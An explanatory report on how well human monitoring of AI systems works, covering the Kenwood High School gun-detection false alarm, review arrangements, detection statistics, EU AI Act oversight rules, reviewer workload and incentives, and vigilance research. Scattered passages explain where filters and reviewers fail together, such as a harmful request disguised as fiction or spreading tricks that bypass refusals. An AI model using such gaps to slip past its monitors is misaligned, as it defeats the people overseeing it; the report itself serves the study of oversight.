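# How well human monitoring of AI inputs and outputs works as a safeguard

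## What human monitoring of an AI system is and how it is scored

Human monitoring of an AI system, or human review, means that a person examines the system's inputs, outputs or proposed actions to find and stop harmful or mistaken ones. Hospitals, schools, law firms, public agencies and AI companies rely on it for systems such as chatbots, programs that write code and software that reads medical scans. It is often the last safeguard in a series, and European Union law will soon require it for many systems.

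A case from Maryland shows the steps in human monitoring of an AI system. The public schools of Baltimore County use Omnilert, software that searches images from some 7,000 cameras for objects that look like guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, it flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student who had a bag of Doritos, outside Kenwood High School. Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilalert?* that alerts above a set threshold go first to the vendor's monitoring staff. They took the bag for a gun. A company spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that the team "verified" the image and forwarded it within seconds to the school district, with a short video and the camera's location. The district's safety staff reviewed the alert and decided there was no weapon. According to a joint school and police statement in the East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips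 for Gun*, the alert came at 7:04 p.m. and was cancelled at 7:05 to 7:06. At 7:17 the principal, who according to the district did not know about the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Police arrived at 7:23, pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him.

The software made a mistake, and one group of reviewers repeated it. A second group corrected it within two minutes, but armed officers still came.

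### Forms of monitoring

The strictest arrangement is approval beforehand, in which nothing takes effect until a person allows it. For example, an agent (an AI system that acts through tools, such as by running commands or sending messages) may show its user an approval prompt, a request to allow or reject one action. Lawyers and engineers call this having a human "in the loop". When the system runs by itself while a person watches and can step in, they call this having a human "on the loop". The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg draws this distinction in a talk summarised by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar. If the person does nothing, the action waits under approval beforehand but goes ahead under live watching.

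After-the-fact review covers conversations or actions that have already happened, usually ones picked out by a filter or a complaint. It comes too late to prevent the first harm, but it can still lead a company to close an account or fix a fault. In a random audit, reviewers read a randomly chosen sample, whether or not anything looked wrong. An audit can be used to estimate how many problems the flagging process missed, provided the sample is large enough to contain some of them. Reviewing only flagged items can't provide that estimate, because they include none of the missed problems.

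In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, considers live oversight the most consequential kind because a person can still intervene before an output takes effect. This is reasonable when one wrong output does the damage, but some faults show up only in aggregate. For example, a hiring system can discriminate over thousands of decisions without any single decision looking unfair. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, therefore distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from "systemic" oversight, in which developers follow a system's behaviour over days or weeks and retrain or redesign it, and from compliance oversight, in which officers enforce rules and contracts.

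The reviewer may be the user who asked for an answer or set an agent a task, or a professional such as a radiologist, who checks an AI tool's reading of a scan and is responsible for the diagnosis. AI companies employ staff to read flagged conversations, and many organisations use contractors for this kind of work or, as in Baltimore County, have a vendor do the first review. One system may have several reviewers. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, an AI tool marks suspected bleeding in a brain scan, the radiologist on duty decides what to do, a senior radiologist audits the recorded diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for a gradual decline in the tool's performance.

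Reviewers also see different things. A reviewer may have the prompt (the user's instruction), the answer, a log of every action the system took, or only the system's own account of what it did. Relying on that account is convenient but weak, because the reviewer can catch only what it mentions or reveals. Even a complete text may not be enough. In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a US bankruptcy judge for a motion containing citations that an AI tool had invented. The firm's procedure for checking citations had not caught them, according to its letter, which is quoted in Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*, but the opposing lawyers did. The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reports about 42 inaccuracies. An invented citation can look exactly like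 a real one, so the reliable way to find it is to look up the case.

### Detecting, judging, acting

Monitoring works as a safeguard only if a person notices the problem, judges correctly how serious it is, and acts on it in time. Any of these steps can fail on its own. Sullivan & Cromwell could have corrected its own motion before filing, but did not notice the problem. At Kenwood, district staff noticed the error and judged it correctly seventeen or eighteen minutes before the police arrived, but their cancellation did not stop a principal who had received the same alert from acting on it. Four students sued in November 2026, and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them, blames gaps in how officials communicated the cancellation and acted on it on its *Omnilert* page. These are allegations, but the official timeline points to the same gaps. The Charles County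 school district uses the same software but sends alerts only to its security team, which its safety director told The Baltimore Banner can prevent miscommunication.

Human overseers can also lack authority over the system. In 2020 the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise British students' grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change the algorithm, according to the EDPS. Reviewers who can overrule a system may still hesitate to do so because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right. This is one reason why Langer and colleagues, in their seminar report, write that effective oversight depends on control over the system and fitting intentions as well as access to the relevant facts.

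Most experiments measure only whether reviewers notice problems. The score is an upper limit on how well review works in practice, because a problem that a reviewer notices but misjudges or reports too late still causes harm.

### Refusals, filters and four measures

Human review is rarely the only safeguard. The model itself may refuse a request because its developers trained it to. An automated filter, or classifier, is a separate program that scores inputs, outputs or actions and blocks or flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the filter catch more but also raise more false alarms. Refusals and filters can fail independently, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the EU's AI Act, lists refusal training and content filtering as distinct measures against AI-made sexual images of people who have not consented. Often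 a first reviewer checks what the filter flags and escalates hard cases to someone with more time, expertise or authority. The catch rates of the filter and the reviewer multiply, so if a filter flags 90% of harmful items and the reviewer recognises 80% of those, together they catch 72%.

Four measures make it possible to compare human reviewers with filters. The base rate is the share of all items that are bad, meaning harmful or mistaken. The catch rate, which engineers call recall or sensitivity, is the share of bad items that a reviewer or filter detects. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable items that are flagged. Precision is the share of flagged items that are bad.

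The table gives invented figures for two reviewers who each read the same 1,000 items, of which 20 are harmful.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items flagged | 16 | 1 |
| Harmful items approved | 4 | 19 |
| Acceptable items flagged | 14 | 29 |
| Acceptable items approved | 966 | 951 |
| Base rate | 2% (20 of 1,000) | 2% (20 of 1,000) |
| Catch rate | 80% (16 of 20) | 5% (1 of 20) |
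| False-alarm rate | 1.4% (14 of 980) | 3.0% (29 of 980) |
| Precision | 53% (16 of 30) | 3% (1 of 30) |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

Reviewer A is good, yet nearly half of A's flags are wrong, because the 1.4% false-alarm rate applies to 980 acceptable items while the catch rate applies to only 20 harmful ones. Precision therefore depends on the base rate as well as on the reviewer, and a precision figure from one setting does not apply to another where harm is rarer. Accuracy is also a poor guide, since a third reviewer who approved all 1,000 items without reading them would be right 98% of the time, more often than B and almost as often as A.

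The bottom row bears on a common argument about coding agents. If users approve 97% of the actions an agent proposes, it is tempting to conclude that they have stopped reading. Some may have. But A and B both approve 97%, and A catches sixteen times as much. Writing *a* for the approval rate, *b* for the base rate, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate,

1 − *a* = *b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*.

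An approval rate alone doesn't show how well a reviewer catches harmful actions, because it also depends on how many actions were harmful and how many harmless ones the reviewer rejected. If 30 of 1,000 proposed actions were harmful, a reviewer who made no mistakes would approve exactly 97%. But if 200 were harmful, a reviewer with the same approval rate would have rejected only 30 actions, and so could have caught at most 15% of the harmful ones.

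### Telling good from bad, and being inclined to say "bad"

The same difficulty arises in memory tests, where psychologists handle it with signal detection theory. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) describes a person who studies 25 faces, then sees the same 25 again and says "yes, I saw that one" to each. The score is perfect, but someone with total amnesia who always says yes would get the same score, so it is not evidence of memory. The test also has to include new faces. For the same reason, a test of human review needs both harmful and acceptable items, and the tester has to know which are which.

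The theory supposes that each item gives the observer an impression of a certain strength, and that the impressions from the two kinds of item overlap. The observer picks a cut-off and says "bad" to anything above it. How far apart the two sets of impressions lie is discriminability, the ability to tell good from bad. Where the observer puts the cut-off is response bias, the inclination to say "bad" at all. With *z* standing for the conversion of a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, discriminability is

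*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate).

Wixted compares someone who recognises 84% of the faces they have seen before and wrongly claims to know 16% of new ones with someone who recognises 98% and wrongly claims to know 50%. The first person scores higher on percentage correct, 84% to 74%, but *d′* is 2.0 for both because their memories are equally good and the second person just says yes more readily. In the table above, *d′* is about 3.0 for Reviewer A and 0.2 for Reviewer B, who does little better than someone picking 30 items at random. The formula assumes that both sets of impressions follow normal curves of equal width, which real data often do not, so small differences in *d′* deserve some caution.

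Instructions and incentives can move the cut-off at which reviewers flag an item. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious may therefore raise both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate without making them any better at seeing what is wrong. Better evidence, such as a full action log instead of a summary, can improve discriminability. If a study reports only how many bad items people caught, readers cannot tell these effects apart.

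Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who oversee AI, and note that scoring someone on detecting unfair outputs requires first choosing a standard of fairness. Much harmful content raises the same problem, since what counts as harmful depends on a policy that two careful readers may apply differently. People disagreed even about the Kenwood picture. The vendor's spokesperson maintained that most people would still see a gun in it, while Allen, after police showed it to him, said it looked like a bag of chips. A search settled that question, but many reviews of AI conversations have no comparable check, and the "true" label is another person's judgement.

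### The legal requirement

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human monitoring of "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to detect anomalies and unexpected performance, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, migration and border uses.

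None of this is binding yet. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed the high-risk rules. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use (Annex III), and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by EU product-safety law (Annex I). The European Parliament and Council kept an exemption for most systems already on the market by then, unless their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

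Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum share of errors that a human overseer must catch. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that its focus on providers neglects causes of automation bias in a system's design and in the setting where people use it, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. *Human oversight of AI*, an In-Mind article by researchers in the field, calls the Act's approach "at best, empirically naïve". It cites studies in which the mere presence of a human made people more willing to accept an AI system, and warns that this trust can grow even where the human reduces no risk. Much will depend on how authorities test compliance. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to costly empirical evaluations. A checklist can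 establish that a hospital has appointed and trained an overseer, but measuring what share of the AI tool's errors that overseer catches requires a test with known errors.

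## What volume and rarity imply for human review

Reviewers can catch only what they read, so the value of human review depends on how many items a system produces, how rare the harmful ones are, and how often reviewers recognise them. Suppose a chatbot service handles 10 million conversations a day and that 100 of them, or one in 100,000, are harmful. A reviewer reads 200 conversations in an eight-hour shift, about 2.4 minutes each, and recognises 80% of the harmful ones. The service could have its reviewers read everything, a random 1%, or only what an automated filter flags. The filter flags 95% of harmful conversations and 0.1% of harmless ones.

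| What reviewers read | Conversations per day | Reviewers needed | Harmful conversations caught, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000,000 | 50,000 | 80 |
| A random 1% | 100,000 | 500 | 0.8 |
| What the filter flags | 10,095 | 51 | 76 |

With the filter, the service needs only about a thousandth of the staff to catch nearly as many harmful conversations as it would by reading everything. The random sample contains an average of one harmful conversation a day, so it is almost useless for stopping harm, though it may be useful as an audit.

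The filter's precision is still under 1%, because along with 95 harmful conversations it flags about 10,000 acceptable ones, or 0.1% of almost 10 million. If reviewers also mistake 1% of the acceptable conversations they read for harmful ones, those working from the filter's flags would raise about 100 false alarms a day while correctly identifying 76 harmful conversations. Reviewers reading everything would correctly identify 80 but raise about 100,000 false alarms, and someone would have to check those verdicts too.

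Real services can be much larger. OpenAI announced in the summer of 2026 that its products had more than 1 billion active users, CTV News reported. By November, ChatGPT alone had 1.2 billion weekly users, who made 1.5 billion images a week, according to figures from its product lead, Adam Fry, in ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's latest disclosed figure for messages is more than 2.5 billion a day, according to Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*. That figure is probably out of date, since an OpenAI paper cited by the software vendor Panto counted 18 billion messages a week, or about 2.6 billion a day, from 700 million weekly users in July 2025. At the same rate per person, 1.2 billion users would send about 4.4 billion messages a day.

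Even the older figure of 2.5 billion messages a day is far more than people can read. If a conversation averages ten messages (a guess), that is 250 million conversations a day, 25 times the invented service's volume. Reading them all would take 1.25 million reviewers every day, and reading only those flagged by a filter as good as that service's would take about 1,260. Images are quicker to check, but checking all of ChatGPT's at ten seconds each would still take about 74,000 people a day.

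### Which number matters most

The next table keeps the invented service's filter and reviewers as they are and changes only the base rate.

| Base rate | Harmful per day | Flagged per day | Filter's precision | Harmful caught | Reviewer-days per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 19,490 | 49% | 7,600 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,949 | 8.7% | 760 | 0.07 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 10,095 | 0.94% | 76 | 0.66 |
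| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 10,009 | 0.09% | 7.6 | 6.6 |

Once harm is rarer than about 1 in 10,000, the workload hardly falls as harm becomes rarer, because nearly all of it consists of false alarms. Each tenfold drop in the base rate then means about ten times as much review work per catch. The reviewers' skill has a smaller effect. Halving their catch rate from 80% to 40% doubles the work per catch, and raising it from 80% to 100% increases catches from 76 to 95 a day.

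Reviewers' skill matters more for how much harm gets through. If they have an 80% catch rate, the service misses 24 harmful conversations a day, and at 40% it misses 62. The base rate therefore largely determines the cost of review, and the catch rates of the filter and the reviewers determine the share of harm that review stops.

The operator can't choose the base rate, but it has some control over the filter's false-alarm rate, which determines how many reviewers it needs. At 1% instead of 0.1%, the filter would flag about 100,000 conversations a day and need roughly 500 reviewers. At 0.01%, it would need six. Raising the filter's threshold to reach 0.01% would also lower its catch rate, so reducing the number of reviewers without that loss would require a better filter.

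Assuming that reviewers catch 80% of harmful conversations throughout favors unfiltered reading, because people tend to detect targets less reliably when they are rare. Someone who reads 200 random conversations a day would see a harmful one about once every 500 working days, or two years, while someone reading flagged conversations would see nearly two a day.

### What a clean sample proves

If reviewers read 30,000 randomly chosen conversations and find nothing harmful, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the rate of harm is no higher than about 1 in 10,000. If the true rate is *r*, the chance that a random sample of *n* conversations contains no harmful ones is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, here 3/30,000.

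At 10 million conversations a day, that limit still allows up to 1,000 harmful ones. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful conversation they read. If they catch 80%, the limit rises to 3/(0.8 × *n*), which allows up to 1,250 harmful conversations a day.

The invented service actually has 100 a day, but reviewers would find nothing in about four out of five such samples, each of which takes 150 reviewer-days to read. To bring the limit down to 100 a day, they would have to read 375,000 conversations without finding anything. The sample must also be random across users and hours, because a sample from office hours cannot rule out a problem that occurs at night.

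Checking the filter's misses this way is even harder. The filter lets through 5 harmful conversations a day, about 1 in 2 million of those it does not flag. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, even perfect reviewers would have to read about 6 million unflagged conversations and find no harmful ones. To measure how much rare harm a filter catches, an operator usually has to test it on examples already known to be harmful.

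The method is more practical when errors are common enough to matter in small samples. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) uses it to ask when a worker may stop checking an AI system's drafts. In his worked case, looking for a defect in a draft takes five minutes on average and repairing one takes ten, but a missed defect wastes 600 minutes. Checking is then no longer worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are defective. To establish with 95% confidence that the defect rate is below that threshold, somebody must check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no defects.

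### Two ways to combine checkers

The invented service could connect its filter and its reviewers in two ways. In one, both examine every conversation and either can block it, so a harmful conversation gets through only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, the miss rates multiply. The filter misses 5% and the reviewers miss 20%, so together they miss 1%. However, this requires 50,000 reviewers to read everything, and the false alarms of both add up. The arrangement suits small volumes with high stakes. The AI Act's rule that two people must separately confirm a biometric match works the same way, since either of them can stop a wrong one.

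In the other arrangement, people review only what the filter flags, so the overall catch rate is the filter's catch rate multiplied by the reviewers', here 76%. This requires far less human review, but even perfect reviewers cannot catch what the filter misses.

Reviewers are independent of the filter if they are as likely to recognise a harmful conversation it missed as any other harmful conversation. This is often doubtful, because conversations that are hard for the filter to recognise may also be hard for people. A request for dangerous instructions disguised as a scene in a novel could fool both. Of the five harmful conversations that the filter misses each day, independent reviewers would catch four. If reviewers instead miss all five, 50,000 people reading everything would add nothing to the 95 that the filter would have blocked alone.

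Shared blind spots have the opposite effect when reviewers see only flagged items. The filter misses the conversations that reviewers are most likely to misjudge, so reviewers do better on the ones they see. With complete overlap, the service catches 80 a day instead of 76. For the same reason, a catch rate measured on flagged items may overstate how well the same reviewers would do on items the filter missed.

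Two checkers are more likely to share mistakes if they work from the same evidence. At Kenwood High School, the vendor's staff looked at the image that had misled the software and made the same mistake. *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, a summary of a Wharton discussion, describes a related problem in a study of radiologists by the economist Alex Moehring. The radiologists did not account for how often they and the AI tool were looking at the same information, so they in effect counted it twice. Moehring suggests that a slightly weaker AI system can sometimes work better alongside a person if it draws on information the person does not have. His study concerns how people weigh an AI prediction and does not measure how much their misses overlap with the tool's, but it gives a reason not to assume that a second opinion is independent.

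### Running day and night

An AI service runs day and night, so the 51 reviewers in the example must be on duty every day of the week. That takes 72 people working five days each, before allowing for holidays and illness. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes more than four people on 40-hour weeks, so a small organisation with a single overseer covers less than a quarter of the hours in a week. If its system runs all the time and the overseer goes home at six on Friday evening, a problem that arises five minutes later waits almost 63 hours, until nine on Monday morning.

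In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) consider AI systems that do AI research. Many copies can work in parallel around the clock, producing more experiments, code and decisions to review in a given time than human researchers do. This could widen what they call the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight an organisation needs and the oversight it achieves. They say automation might also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs, they can be monitored continuously in a way that human employees would not accept, and other AI tools can do some of the checking. They propose ways to measure which effect is larger but do not estimate it.

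If flags arrive faster than people can read them, the queue keeps growing. If the invented service had 45 reviewers instead of 51, they could read 9,000 conversations a day while 10,095 arrived. After 30 days, nearly 33,000 would be waiting, and a new flag would take more than three and a half days to reach a reviewer.

Having just enough staff for an average day is also risky. The 51 reviewers can read 10,200 conversations a day, only 105 more than arrive on an average day. If the number of flags doubles for one day, perhaps because a new trick for getting round the model's refusals spreads online, the team would need about three months to clear the backlog. With 60 reviewers, it would need less than five days. A review team that has to respond quickly needs people who have little to do on an ordinary day, and their jobs are an obvious target for cost-cutting.

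Reviewers can also be overloaded without the operator noticing. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives the limit as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of items, *L* the time a proper review of one takes, and *C* the reviewers' total time. Beyond that limit, reviewers must skip items or hurry. Suppose the invented service doubles in size but keeps its 51 reviewers, who now read about half of the flags. They catch about 77 harmful conversations a day, nearly the same as before, but the number missed rises from 24 to 123. An operator who tracks only what reviewers find would not see that increase.

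Naito cites research on patent examiners to show how hurrying affects review. When promotions left examiners fewer hours for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less often valid. Patent offices may soon face more time pressure. Japan's received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, a surge that the trade press linked to AI-assisted drafting. That is far smaller than ChatGPT's volume, but one application can contain dozens of claims and run to more than a hundred pages.

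Hiring may not keep up with the review workload. Naito shows that if the workload grows by a fixed percentage each year and review capacity by a fixed amount, the workload eventually exceeds capacity, whatever the starting margin. If the workload grows 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays flat, doubling the staff delays that point by 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the workload by 95% delays it by 11.4 years. Slowing the growth helps more, for instance by limiting how much each person may submit, as the preprint server arXiv did in 2026 with a cap of two papers a month. The mathematics is sound, but the assumption about hiring fits a patent office better than an AI company, whose income may grow with its traffic. If capacity also grows by a percentage, the workload overtakes it only by growing faster. Naito limits the argument to fields where anyone can submit material and no mechanical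 test can settle whether it is correct.

Even a short queue may be too long to prevent harm. If a harmful conversation lasts twenty minutes and a reviewer opens it four hours later, the user already has the answer. With that delay, reviewers would catch the example's 76 harmful conversations a day only after they had ended. To prevent the first harm, the service would have to hold every flagged conversation until someone had read it, which would delay about 105 acceptable conversations for each harmful one.

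### Paying for careful review

The calculations so far take the reviewers' catch rate as given, but it depends on how much effort they make. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who study operations at Wharton, argue that as AI systems improve and errors become rare, careful checking seldom changes anything, so a firm has to pay reviewers steeply more to make the effort. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises this argument, which they call the "human-AI contracting paradox".

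A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. An AI system produces an answer and a reviewer either checks it carefully or passes it on unread. The employer cannot see which, but learns whether the final answer is right and pays a reward *R* if it is. Careful checking costs the reviewer effort worth *k*. It makes a difference only if the AI system was wrong, which has probability *b*, and the reviewer notices, which has probability *c*. It is therefore worth the reviewer's trouble only if

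*R* × *b* × *c* ≥ *k*, or *R* ≥ *k* / (*b* × *c*).

If careful review takes effort worth 50 cents per answer and catches 80% of errors, a reward for each correct final answer must be large enough to justify that effort. When the AI system is wrong one time in ten, the reward must be at least $6.25 per answer. The minimum rises to $62.50 at one error in a hundred and $625 at one in a thousand. Nearly all of that money is paid for answers that were already right before review.

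Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version, in which reviewers can choose any level of effort. Reviewers in the model know the AI system's error rate and the pay rule, and weigh money against effort. Each further bit of effort is at least as burdensome as the last and improves detection by no more. If pay rises in proportion to accuracy and reviewers are indifferent to risk, the expected payment must grow at least as fast as 1/*b*. More elaborate rules based on accuracy, ordinary spot checks and comparisons with other reviewers do not remove the problem. For these, Yin and colleagues prove only that the payment must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/*b*, which rises much more slowly but still without limit.

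How far this applies to real review teams depends on the model's assumptions. Pay in the model cannot fall below zero. If employers could impose a large fine for each missed error, they could create the same incentive cheaply, and the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit gives radiologists and lawyers some of that incentive. The result also covers only pay based on whether the final answer is right. A bounty for each AI error found would have to be just as large, $625 at one error in a thousand, but the employer would pay it only about once in 1,250 answers, or 50 cents per answer on average. Many people would dislike depending on such rare payments. Finally, the model leaves out professional pride and a sense of duty, so it cannot establish Wharton's claim that professional norms alone cannot sustain attention when AI rarely fails.

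According to Wharton's summary, a firm facing these costs may reasonably delay adopting a better AI system, drop the review and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The firm may do better with a system that tends to fail on predictable tasks, because reviewers can then concentrate on those.

Some decline in checking would make sense even with perfect incentives. In Lijo's model, the worker takes full account of the consequences of every missed defect and still stops checking when errors become rare enough. Until then, a better AI system shortens the checking but leaves the share of drafts that go out with a defect unchanged. The danger is that a worker overestimates the system. With the same figures as before, a worker who underestimates the error rate tenfold can appear to save about 12 minutes a task while actually losing 33.5 minutes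 once someone has dealt with the extra defects. Lijo tested this with an AI model as the reviewer, checking briefs against company filings. When he told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The test is not direct evidence about people, but it does show the predicted pattern in a reviewer that cannot get tired.

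To fix the incentive problem, Yin and colleagues propose that the employer secretly replace a small share of the AI system's answers with wrong ones and pay the reviewer a bonus for each one corrected. The bonus needed then depends on the share of test items, not on how often the AI system errs. In the simplified version, if 2% of items are tests, a bonus of $31.25 makes careful checking worthwhile for the reviewer at any error rate and costs the employer about 50 cents per item. In an ordinary spot check, by contrast, the AI system's answer is nearly always right, so a reviewer who doesn't check carefully nearly always passes.

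The remedy works only if reviewers cannot recognise a test item without checking it. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering the AI system's answers or reusing its past mistakes, which look more natural but are limited in number. In their simulations, combining the method with selective sampling cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by about 80% on survey data and 70% on protein data. No real reviewers took part, so these savings depend on an assumed relation between pay, effort and accuracy.

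Seeded items can also measure the team's catch rate, and this use does not depend on anybody's pay. If 2% of the conversations that the invented service's reviewers read were tests, each reviewer would see four a day and the whole team about 200. One day of tests would be enough to estimate the catch rate to within about six percentage points for harm that resembles the test items.

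## Sustained attention and rare events

Most doubts about human monitoring rest on psychological experiments in which people watch for a long time or look for things that are rarely there. Reviewers of AI systems often do both. The calculations for the invented chatbot service used a fixed detection rate of 80%, regardless of how rare harmful conversations are or how long reviewers have been working. The experiments suggest that reviewers miss more when harmful conversations are rare and when they are late in a shift, and that the size of the drop varies greatly with the task.

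### Watching for a long time

During the Second World War, British aircrews on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched, according to *Workload Transition*. The Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a simplified version of the task.

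In Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, a pointer moved round a blank dial one step a second. At irregular intervals it made a double step, and the observer had to press a key. This happened 12 times in each half hour of the two-hour session, or about once in 150 movements. Observers missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour, 26% in the second, 27% in the third and 28% in the fourth. Psychologists call this early decline in performance the vigilance decrement. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) notes that later studies often found it after about 15 minutes, and sooner in difficult tasks.

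Researchers disagree about why detection declines over time. One theory holds that sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource, which fits the finding that detection falls faster when items arrive faster. Another holds that monotony leaves people under-stimulated, so their attention lapses. The main worry is overloaded reviewers if the first theory is right, and reviewers who watch a well-behaved system all day with nothing to do if the second is.

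### Looking for rare things

In a 2005 study in *Nature*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered pictures, loosely modelled on baggage X-rays, for a target object. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Even after filtering, reviewers in the invented service face about the hardest of these conditions, because just under 1% of the flagged conversations are harmful.

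Detection can fall much further. Players of a phone game about baggage screening looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some rare items may also have been harder to see, but the result suggests that a moderator who finds spam all day could overlook a rarer kind of harm.

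Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe compared how mammography readers judged the same cancers in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and in a setting where it was common. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that readers missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the other setting.

Such misses could occur because people need an object to look more suspicious before they call it a target, or because they stop searching sooner after a long run of pictures without targets. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found evidence for both. As targets became rarer, observers grew more reluctant to say "target" and answered "nothing there" more quickly, although their ability to tell targets from other objects stayed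 the same.

A change in the cut-off alone can make a reviewer miss many more bad items. A reviewer with a *d′* of 2.5 who flags 10% of acceptable items catches 89% of bad ones. If the cut-off shifts so that the reviewer flags only 1% of acceptable items, the catch rate drops to 57% with no change in *d′*.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's cut-off for reporting one shifted towards "nothing there" by 1.80 standard deviations, a very large effect, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, which may mean that journals favoured striking results and that the true shift is smaller.

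In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff argued that many misses happened because people accidentally pressed the wrong key. Twenty people looked for a tool among toys, fruit, clothes and birds in 1,400 displays, and answered in less than three seconds on average. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. The table compares their miss rates with those from 2005.

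| Share of displays with a target | 50% | 10% | 1% or 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner | 7% | 16% | 30% (at 1%) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no correction | 10% | 19% | 31% (at 2%) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, correction allowed | 4% | 10% | 10% (at 2%) |

Before making corrections, the people with the extra key had missed 8%, 19% and 27% of the tools, much like the others. They then corrected many of these misses, so they must have noticed those tools, but too late to stop themselves from pressing "absent" out of habit.

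The paper's title claims more than this. Even with corrections, misses rose from 4% to 10%. The experiment had ten people per group and 20 targets each in the rarest condition, so it could easily have failed to confirm a real increase. Slips of this kind also depend on speed, so Fleck and Mitroff doubt that they explain misses in radiology, where a reader spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. They also cite a laboratory study in which rarity had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. That study is hard to reconcile with the later mammography result, unless readers behave differently when they know they are being tested.

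Inattention may matter more than either the cut-off or early quitting. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter and, after one in four searches, asked whether they had been thinking about the task. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity on accuracy. The evidence depends on people's own reports, and even the rarest targets appeared in 10% of displays. Mind wandering cannot be the whole explanation, because it made people slower to answer "nothing there", whereas rarity makes them faster.

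### Automation and the person who watches it

People in these experiments searched without help, whereas someone who oversees an automated system watches a machine do the work, usually correctly. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that this arrangement undermines itself. Designers automate what they can because they consider people unreliable, but they leave an operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Citing Mackworth's work, Bainbridge wrote that people are bad at watching something on which little happens. Taking over also requires skills that fade without practice, and the operator has to do it when something unusual has gone wrong, after first working out what state the process is in.

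An alarm could replace continuous human monitoring, but someone would still have to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She also argued that even a trained operator cannot check in real time that a computer's decisions are correct if it makes them faster than a person can, or from more information. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable.

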